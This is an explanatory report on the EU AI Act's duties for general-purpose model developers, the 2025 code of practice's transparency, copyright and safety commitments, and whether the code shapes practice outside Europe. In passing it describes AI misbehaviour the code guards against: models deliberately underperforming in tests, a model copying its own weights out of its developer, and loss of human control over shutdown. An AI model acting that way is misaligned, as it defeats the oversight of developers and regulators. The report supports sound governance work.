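# The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI and its influence outside Europe

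## The EU's rules for general-purpose models and the patchwork around them

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, sets rules for companies that develop, sell or use artificial intelligence in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act covers AI products and their uses, but one chapter places duties directly on companies that develop the large models underlying such products, including the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet those duties.

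Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, while the risks are global. A European law on model developers therefore applies largely to foreign companies. Informed people disagree about whether it changes what those companies and their governments do outside Europe.

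### Why the Act regulates models separately from products

The Act began as something close to a product-safety law. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces its system of checks to the EU's existing safety legislation for ordinary products. In that tradition, regulators start with what a product is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page accordingly lists four levels of risk for AI systems. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit, and light duties or none on most other systems.

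A language model fits badly into this scheme because it has no single intended use. The same model may draft emails in one product and screen job applicants in another, and its developer may know little about either. Lawmakers addressed this late in the negotiations by adding a separate set of rules for models.

The best argument for regulating models themselves is that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, training establishes a model's abilities, every system that runs on the model inherits them, and no single application reveals them all. In their example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. The developer controls both, although the images may appear anywhere the model is available. A regulator who looked only at finished products would step in after the developer had made the important decisions. The European Commission's *General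 FAQ* adds the more practical reason that a company building a product on somebody else's model cannot meet its own duties under the Act without knowing what the model can and cannot do.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes clear roles for the model's developer, the product's maker and the user, and that AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision, strain that assumption. All three may contribute to an agent's failure.

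### Which models and which companies

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Those words alone are not enough to settle a borderline case, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The total number used to train a model is its training compute.

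Counting the arithmetic operations used in training captures both a model's size and the amount of data in one figure, because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiplied by the number of training examples. Engineers commonly estimate six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). On that estimate, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose 10^23 because it considers that much compute typical for a billion-parameter model with a large training set, and the Act's preamble treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality. Models of that size are small by current standards, and some phones can run them, so the law's basic tier covers many companies whose models are far from the most advanced.

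The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy", and the compute threshold alone does not decide whether a model is in scope. A model that only transcribes speech, only plays chess or only forecasts the weather is out of scope even if it was trained with 10^24 operations. A model below the threshold may still be in scope if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that ignores them takes a risk.

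The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or for free. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the law to these providers whether they are established inside or outside the Union. A provider can place a model on the market as a download, through a cloud service or in an app. The Commission interprets the term to include a model that a company runs only internally, if the process that uses it is essential to a service the company provides to others. A business that adapts another company's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, which very few adaptations do.

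An American or Chinese developer that never offered its models in the EU would have no obligations to the Commission under these rules, but it would give up European customers. The prospect of losing those customers is the main source of whatever leverage the EU has.

### Systemic risk and the two tiers of duty

The Act adds a second, heavier tier of rules for models with systemic risk. Article 3 ties this risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread widely through the products that depend on the models. The European Commission's August 2026 notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gave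 a more concrete list of risks, which included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for the basic tier. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. At the same time, it can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

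The definition of systemic risk is tied to the most advanced models, but the 10^25 threshold is fixed, so as training runs grow, it covers more models that are no longer among the leaders. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to a change. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, but the Act's text still had 10^25 as of 27 July 2026.

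What must a provider actually do? Article 53 contains the duties of the basic tier, which apply to every provider:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have reserved their works;
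- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights (its trained parameters), its architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not cover models that carry systemic risk. Most providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

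Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the Union;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure against theft and misuse.

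These provisions are short and ambiguous. They do not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is too high. The code of practice supplies much of this detail, and a provider that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

### When the rules apply

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code of practice |
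| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For the first year, providers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. The Commission said it would use the time to work with providers and would treat signatories that did not yet follow all of the code as acting in good faith. The last date, set by Article 111, gives developers two extra years for their older models, many of which will have few users by then.

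An amending law of July 2026, known as the AI omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk products to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. By early December 2026, the Commission had therefore held its enforcement powers over model providers for four months.

### The patchwork, and the question it raises

Outside the EU, developers of advanced models face a patchwork of laws and voluntary commitments that no single body oversees. The oldest part is the companies' own safety policies. In these, a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and how it will respond, and it can change the policy at any time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish such policies, with no penalty for breaking the promise. The G7, a group of seven large democracies,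 produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. Several governments have set up AI institutes to test models and study their risks, the best known being the UK AI Security Institute, though Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings. California and China have binding rules. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, puts duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. China's rules for generative AI services open to its public have applied since August 2023 and focus largely on the content those services produce. But Schwab and colleagues, who mapped twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States and China, found none outside the EU that legally requires model developers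 to evaluate their models.

The two standard accounts of how EU law might spread outside Europe are both called the Brussels effect, a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced in 2012. The de facto Brussels effect occurs when companies follow an EU rule worldwide because one way of working is cheaper or simpler for them than two. The de jure Brussels effect occurs when other governments write EU rules into their own law. The EU's data-protection law of 2016, the GDPR, is the usual example of both. Many firms rebuilt their data systems once and used them everywhere, and countries such as Brazil passed similar laws. For AI models, the effect would be de facto if a developer applied its European risk assessments to a model it sells only in America, and de jure if a parliament elsewhere enacted something like Article 55.

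The EU's rules can also influence companies and other governments without being copied, by serving as an anchor. An anchor here means a binding set of rules with which voluntary schemes and other governments' rules align. A developer might write one global safety policy that satisfies the Commission, or a foreign regulator might accept a report that the developer first prepared for the Commission. Similarity to the European rules is weak evidence of anchoring on its own, because Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety policies in 2023, well before the code existed. The EU's rules are an anchor only if companies or governments adjust to them and do something they would not otherwise have done.

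For the EU's binding rules to discipline other jurisdictions, they must first have force inside Europe, which depends on whether developers accept them and whether the Commission can make developers comply. They must then change conduct in places where the Commission has no authority. The second condition is much harder to meet, and harder to observe.

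## What the code requires and what signing changes

The code of practice expands the short duties in Articles 53 and 55 into forty measures, according to EPRS's *EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The code has three chapters, two of which, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The much longer chapter on safety and security contains 32 of the forty measures and applies to providers of models with systemic risk.

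### Who wrote the code

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), more than a thousand participants contributed, including model developers, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. The experts divided the work among four groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should organise itself to manage it. Yoshua Bengio chaired the technical group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on company governance.

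Work began with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) announced that the AI Office had scheduled the first for 23 October. The experts published three drafts. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists sixteen commitments on systemic risk, and the final text has ten. The drafters missed their May 2025 deadline and finished about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

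The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported complaints from both industry and lawmakers. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, called the final version too prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. A group of members of the European Parliament objected that the drafters had made late cuts to public transparency and weakened the provisions on risk assessment. They also asked why most model providers had reportedly received the full final draft when nobody had consulted Parliament on the changes. One of them, Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act, said providers had "obtained important concessions". If he is right, the companies' later signatures are weaker evidence that the EU made them do something they would have resisted.

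### Transparency and copyright

Signatories to the transparency chapter document each model they place on the EU market, usually by filling in a standard form. The form, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, covers the model's design, size, training data, training compute and energy use. Each item is marked as intended for one or more of the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build products on the model. For example, the AI Office can obtain the training compute to two significant figures and national authorities can obtain its order of magnitude, but the companies get neither figure. Signatories give these companies their part of the form without being asked, and answer any further necessary questions within 14 days. The AI Office and national authorities must request their parts and give a legal basis. Signatories keep old versions of the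 form until ten years after the model's release. They don't have to publish any of the information, but are encouraged to consider doing so.

The copyright chapter requires signatories to write a single copyright policy. Their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, must not bypass paywalls and must skip sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent large-scale infringers. Crawlers must also obey robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages of a website to leave alone. Signatories must also take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works unlawfully, and name a contact for rights holders' complaints. A company can do all this and still infringe copyright, because the chapter covers only the duty to have a policy. National courts, and ultimately the Court of Justice, decide what copyright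 law means.

### The ten commitments on safety and security

The third chapter matters most for advanced AI. Its chairs wrote it for only about five to fifteen companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, roughly in the order a company would carry them out.

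A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which describes the company's methods for all its models. The company explains in it how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which protections it will add as its models become more dangerous, and when it will run lighter tests between full assessments. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. The AI Office receives the framework without redactions. After release, the company reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has grounds to think the framework is failing or that its staff are not following it.

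The second commitment is to identify each model's systemic risks and to write scenarios of how they could come about. Every signatory must assess four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including the risk that a model makes such weapons much easier to develop or obtain;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
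- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The drafters' examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. The company itself judges whether its model poses a systemic risk of these kinds. If it considers discrimination and concludes, with reasons, that the risk is not systemic, it has little more to do about it under this chapter.

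Commitment 3 requires a company to analyze each risk. The company gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, estimates its probability and severity, and continues to monitor the model after release. The rules on testing are fairly exact. Testers must draw out a model's dangerous abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and they must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the drafters consider 20 business days a suitable minimum for most tests. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searched early and found nobody suitable or the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed a full assessment. The rules on estimating risk are much looser, and a rating such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough.

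The process leads to the acceptance decision in Commitment 4. For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which must be above what the model has reached. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must stop developing, releasing or using the model until it has added protections and repeated the assessment. It may have to withdraw a model that is already on the market.

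Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, which limit what a model will do. A company might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access only to vetted customers at first. The mitigations it chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to break them.

Commitment 6 requires the company to protect the model's weights from theft. The company must name the attackers it intends to keep out, including at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no prior access to the company. A major state has far greater resources than that, but the company must add any other attackers it expects. It must also plan for insiders, including an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. A model weaker than one that anybody can download is exempt, presumably because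 a thief would gain very little by stealing it.

Under Commitment 7, the company sends the results to the AI Office in a model report. In it, the company explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold. The report also includes the relevant test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. For each relevant test, the company supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which let the AI Office see what a score of, say, 60 per cent on a biology test means in practice.

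Commitment 8 assigns responsibility for systemic risk within the company. A board committee or similar body should oversee the risk, the executives whose departments create it should manage it, another executive should monitor how they do so, and an audit function should check the whole arrangement. In the arrangement the drafters presume to be sufficient, the monitoring executive cannot also run research or product development. The division of roles proved hard to interpret, so in October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study with a checklist for companies.

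Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The time runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, even indirectly, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report is due within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
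- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission has since issued a template (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*). Companies still have to judge which events are serious enough to report, and *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code*, a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the reporting criteria among the questions the code leaves open.

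The tenth commitment requires companies to keep records and to publish summaries of the framework and the model reports. They must keep detailed documentation of each model available to the AI Office for at least ten years after release. They must publish the summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and the company initially decides whether publication is necessary.

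### One model, from notification to an incident

Suppose a company that has signed all three chapters learns on 1 March 2027 that its next model will pass 10^25 operations. The model is its first with systemic risk, and it plans to release the model in the EU on 1 September. On 10 November the company learns that attackers have used the model to wreck a water utility's control systems beyond repair. It resolves the incident on 20 January 2028.

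| Latest date | What the company owes | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Notification that the model will reach the threshold | The Commission |
| 12 April 2027 | Approved safety and security framework | The AI Office, within five business days of approval |
| 1 September 2027 | Model report | The AI Office |
| 1 September 2027 | Model documentation form | Companies that build on the model see part of it; authorities on request |
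| 1 September 2027 | Summary of the training content | The public |
| 12 November 2027 | First incident report | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| 10 December 2027 | First update on the incident, then one at least every four weeks | The same authorities |
| 1 March 2028 | Updated model report, if the model is still among the company's most capable | The AI Office |
| 20 March 2028 | Final incident report | The same authorities |

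Some of these dates can move. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full model report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends its main reasons for release without delay. The model could then be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office has the test results. The company may also have to update its report before March. If the attack on the utility undermines the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, the company must revise the report within a reasonable time and may have to reassess its framework.

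The company does not need the AI Office's permission to release the model. It makes the decision itself, reports its reasons and answers for them afterwards. In this example, the AI Office receives the framework more than four months before release, so officials could object early, but the report on the model itself may arrive on the day of release.

The table also shows that little of this material reaches anyone outside the company and the authorities. The AI Office will know things about American models that other governments may not, and EU law obliges it to keep much of that confidential. In their statement, the chairs urged it to use its knowledge in international forums and to work closely with other jurisdictions, while respecting trade secrets. Unless it does, foreign regulators can learn from the code's text and the published summaries but not from the reports.

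### What a signature changes

Signing creates no new legal duties, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Signatories can show compliance by a method that the authorities have accepted in advance. The Commission found the code adequate on 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, separately reached the same conclusion.

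The European Commission focuses its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the code. Companies that have not signed must report to the AI Office how they meet the same duties. The Commission suggests they do this with a gap analysis that compares their own measures with those in the code. It also warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Companies can choose which chapters to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove in some other way that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

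The gap analysis makes the code a benchmark even for companies that reject it, and practice so far supports this. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from them that the office expects providers either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, and has seen the supervision from their side. On this reading, a company that refuses to sign makes no promise but still has to explain its compliance in terms of the code.

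Signing the code gives a company limited protection. The code states among its objectives that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A signatory can point to the code as its means of compliance, but the Commission can still conclude that it has breached the Act. A harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give more protection. A company that follows one benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that the law assumes it complies with the duties the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Signatories to the code have no such presumption. Article 53 treats the code as an interim solution, on which providers may rely until a harmonised standard is published.

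When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 also obliges it to take into account commitments made under the code, together with the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, but contains no formula for weighing them. A company that signed and made an honest effort could reasonably hope for a lower fine, while one that signed and then ignored its commitments might find them used against it. The fine would be for breaching the Act, since breaking the code is not an offence in itself.

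Signing also brings a company into discussions about how to apply the code. Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently, according to the European Commission. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, members discussed how information on the real-world use of models could supplement companies' pre-release tests, and what companies should disclose about their web crawlers. The code uses words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" throughout, so the companies that help to interpret them have some influence over how demanding it becomes.

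The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due no later than the summer of 2027. It can issue guidance in the meantime. After an update, the AI Office invites existing signatories to sign the new version, and they may decline. A substantially stricter code would therefore bind them only if they agreed to it. The chairs wanted a mechanism for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in rare cases.

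### What the code leaves to the provider

The code lets companies decide how much risk is too much, which is the most important question it leaves open. Companies must define risk tiers, justify them and respect them, but the code itself sets none. One developer might decide that a model poses an unacceptable biological risk once it gives a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen. Another might draw the line at a model that helps trained virologists design a new one. Both thresholds are measurable, and both companies could write a justification. If tests showed that a model crossed only the first threshold, the first developer would have to stop, while the second could go ahead with the same model.

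This design is sensible because nobody has a settled method for measuring these risks, as the chapter's preamble acknowledges, and a threshold that officials fixed in 2025 might have been outdated by 2026. Developers also know far more about their models than officials do. Requiring a company to write down its threshold before release at least lets the AI Office hold the company to it, and a company with an unusually permissive threshold has to defend it in an unredacted document.

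Critics reply that a company which sets the threshold, runs the tests and writes the report is largely supervising itself. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the wide discretion the Act leaves to providers could dilute the constraints on AI agents. In November 2026, three civil society organisations raised a related objection in an open letter to the European Council, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use and test results.

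The objection is largely right about the figures the system depends on. Whether a model falls under the chapter usually depends on the company's own estimate of its training compute, and the company's own staff produce most of the test results. The outside evaluators and random samples do act as checks, and the AI Office can ask for more samples, but the company chooses the evaluators and can sometimes do without them.

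Even if the AI Office could verify every figure in a model report, it would still need a basis for saying that the company had set a threshold wrongly. The code's glossary offers little help, because it defines best practice as whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. The drafters expect companies to go beyond best practice in many places, to the forefront of research and technology, but much of that forefront is also inside the same companies. To show that a threshold is too lax, the AI Office will therefore often have to compare it with what other developers do, and most of the leading developers are American.

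## The case that the code sets a worldwide baseline

An American developer that changes a model to satisfy the AI Office must either sell the changed model everywhere or build another for customers outside Europe. Supporters of the code expect most developers to sell one model, because a second would cost more than it saved. If they are right, the code sets a minimum standard for advanced AI even in countries that have never adopted it. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, notes that supporters of the AI Act have similarly presented the whole law as a likely global standard.

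Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, quotes Bradford's claim that "market forces alone are often sufficient" to turn an EU standard into a global one, so the argument doesn't require anyone outside Europe to admire European law. Greenleaf distinguishes this "Brussels effect" from the extraterritorial reach of EU law, though people often confuse the two. When the Commission makes an American company test a model it sells in France, that is not yet a Brussels effect, because the Commission is applying EU law to the EU market.

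### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argued that EU rules spread in this way under five conditions. The EU's market must be large, the EU must have the capacity to regulate, and its rules must be strict. The targets of the rules must not be able to move out of reach easily. It must also be hard for companies to follow the rules in only one market, a condition Bradford called non-divisibility. The theory grew out of other kinds of regulation, so each condition needs checking against frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models.

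The EU has about 450 million residents under one set of rules, so a developer cannot avoid the Act by giving up one or two small countries. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adapts Bradford's conditions to AI and adds that international companies must serve the market, since a purely European firm has no foreign customers to whom it could extend the rules. Frontier AI easily meets that condition. But population is only a rough guide to leverage. A developer weighs its profit in Europe against the cost of staying, and a company with few European customers has little to lose by leaving.

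Regulatory capacity means the ability to write workable rules and to punish companies that break them. The code is good evidence of the first ability. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, credits the code's quality to the nine specialists who led the work on safety and to the participation of every Western frontier developer. The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months after gaining its powers, it had not fined any provider, so the evidence for the second ability is what the law allows.

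The code can add something abroad only if it is stricter than the rules other countries already have. A policy brief by the think tank interface (2025) described the Act's duties as the first binding requirements anywhere for model documentation, safety evaluations and systemic risk assessments. The code also went further than developers' own policies. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who had commented on the drafts, wrote that no company's safety policy fully covered the four risks that every signatory must assess. Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation, and Meta's did not address loss of control.

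Campos gave a more specific example. About ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic dropped insiders from the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand. Campos suspected that Anthropic had found the standard harder to meet than it expected, and preferred changing the commitment to breaking it. The code requires signatories to plan for insiders, and a company cannot rewrite that requirement as it can its own policy.

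Bradford's condition about targets depends on the difference between capital and customers. An investor may avoid a financial rule by moving money to another country, but a developer that moves its headquarters from Paris to San Francisco still has to follow EU rules to reach customers in Paris. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a developer may still be bound by the rules if it keeps a model in-house.

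Siegmann and Anderljung broaden this condition to cover demand. If compliance made models so expensive or so much worse that Europeans stopped buying them, the market would shrink and companies would have less reason to stay. European customers have few alternatives to compliant frontier models, because every provider that sells one in the EU has the same duties. They could switch to smaller models, whose providers have lighter duties, but would lose some capability.

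All of this explains why a company would follow the rules in Europe. But if it could cheaply separate its European business from the rest, it would have no reason to follow them elsewhere. The case for a worldwide baseline therefore depends above all on non-divisibility, which is also the condition people dispute most for AI.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, when the Commission's proposal was sixteen months old and still had no separate rules for general-purpose models. They tentatively concluded that both a de facto and a de jure effect were likely for parts of the law. They expected the strongest de facto effect among large American technology companies that sold "high-risk" products. They estimated that such products made up 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market.

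The forecast was that companies would probably also sell EU-compliant medical devices and some worker-management software outside the EU. This seemed less likely for credit scoring and government systems, which companies often build for a particular region anyway. Some duties, including risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity, also seemed more likely than others to spread beyond the EU.

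Much of their reasoning relied on what they call early forking. A company forks a product when it splits development into two versions. If a rule affects only the last step of development, such as adding a notice on the screen, the company can make a European version at little cost. If the rule changes something fundamental near the start of development, the company has to fork early and then develop and maintain two products in parallel. It can save money by selling the European version in other countries too, provided customers there don't mind the difference.

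They were more cautious about foundation models, an older term for roughly what the Act calls general-purpose models, and wrote only that these "may also" see a de facto effect. They expected any such effect to be indirect. A developer might build its model so that products based on it would meet EU requirements by default, and product makers everywhere would then get the same model. They also noted that lawmakers might add duties for the models themselves, and lawmakers later did.

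Their forecast was therefore not about the code, and the code's success or failure would not settle whether they were right, but their reasoning still applies well to it. The final Act places duties directly on the developer, who no longer has to anticipate what a customer's product will need, and training is about as early as a developer can split a model into separate versions. They also expected companies' adoption of EU rules to encourage other governments to copy those rules, because doing so adds little burden for companies that already follow them.

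Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that the EU should take great care over the rules, because any mistakes might spread with them. Anderljung later became a vice-chair of the group that drafted the code's provisions on company governance.

### Iradukunda's argument about the code

Marie Victoire Iradukunda, a legal researcher, made the case for the code itself in October 2025. It appeared in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety*, a post for the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety. On the account that Schwab and colleagues give of it, the argument runs as follows:

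1. The code's safety measures act on the model throughout, and not on the separate products that companies build with it.
2. A developer serves all its markets with the same model.
3. Customising the model for each market would cost more than applying the measures everywhere.
4. The code therefore becomes the global baseline for companies that sign it.

The code's safety chapter differs from the Act's rules on products because it covers measures that change the model itself, such as filtering training data. A company that sells recruitment software can add a human reviewer for its customers in Germany and leave the reviewer out in Texas without changing the underlying model. But if a developer removes papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data, the finished model will be less able to help with those pathogens wherever people use it.

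Security and testing are also hard to confine to Europe, but for different reasons. The model's weights are the same file on a server in Virginia as on a server in Ireland, so protecting only the Irish copy would not protect the model. A developer whose tests show that its model can help an amateur make a weapon knows this about the version it sells in America too, and would find it awkward to explain later why it acted on the finding only in Europe.

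The argument may even apply to part of the copyright chapter. Developers crawl the web for training text before they know which customers will use the model. A developer that respects robots.txt to follow the EU code will also leave the blocked pages out of the model it sells in Japan, unless it trains a separate model on a second dataset.

The second and third premises concern how developers work and what things cost, so nobody can establish them by reading the code. Critics reply that compliance is divisible, because much of it is paperwork that a company can prepare for Europe alone. Iradukunda's argument is strongest for measures that a developer must build into the model and much weaker for forms and reports.

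Because companies set their own risk thresholds, a worldwide baseline would give users a common procedure but not a common level of safety. A country with no frontier developer and little power over foreign ones would still benefit, because its citizens would use models tested for four serious risks without their government having to spend money or pass a law.

### Comply everywhere, split or leave

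A simple comparison of costs makes the company's choice explicit. Let P be the company's profit from the EU before it pays for compliance, and C the cost of complying there. Let W be the extra cost of applying the same measure worldwide, and D the cost of keeping a separate EU version. The company then has three options:

- complying everywhere leaves it with P − C − W from its decision to stay in Europe;
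- splitting its product leaves it with P − C − D;
- leaving the EU gives it nothing, but costs it nothing either.

A developer that stays in the EU market follows the code worldwide if the added cost of complying outside the EU (W) is no more than the cost of keeping a separate EU version (D). If D is smaller, it follows the code only in the EU. It leaves the EU market if its profit there before these costs (P) is less than the cost of complying there (C) plus the smaller of W and D.

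Suppose a developer has to filter dangerous biology out of its training data. In this invented example, the company makes €600 million a year in the EU, and the filter and its tests cost €40 million. If it sells the filtered model everywhere, it loses another €30 million because some laboratories outside Europe wanted the missing knowledge. A separate European model would cost €200 million for a second training run and round of tests. The company is left with €530 million if it sells the filtered model everywhere and €360 million if it makes two models, so customers outside Europe get the filtered model too.

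The table changes one or two of the invented figures at a time, in millions of euros.

| Situation | P | C | W | D | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter applied before training | 600 | 40 | 30 | 200 | Comply everywhere |
| Many more foreign customers want the missing knowledge | 600 | 40 | 250 | 200 | Split |
| The company has little business in Europe | 60 | 40 | 30 | 200 | Leave |
| A filter on answers that the company can switch off by country | 600 | 40 | 30 | 5 | Split |

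The first and last rows have the same values for P, C and W, so the company's choice differs only because the measure comes at a different stage. These numbers illustrate Siegmann and Anderljung's point about early forking. A company may therefore apply one part of the code worldwide and another only in Europe.

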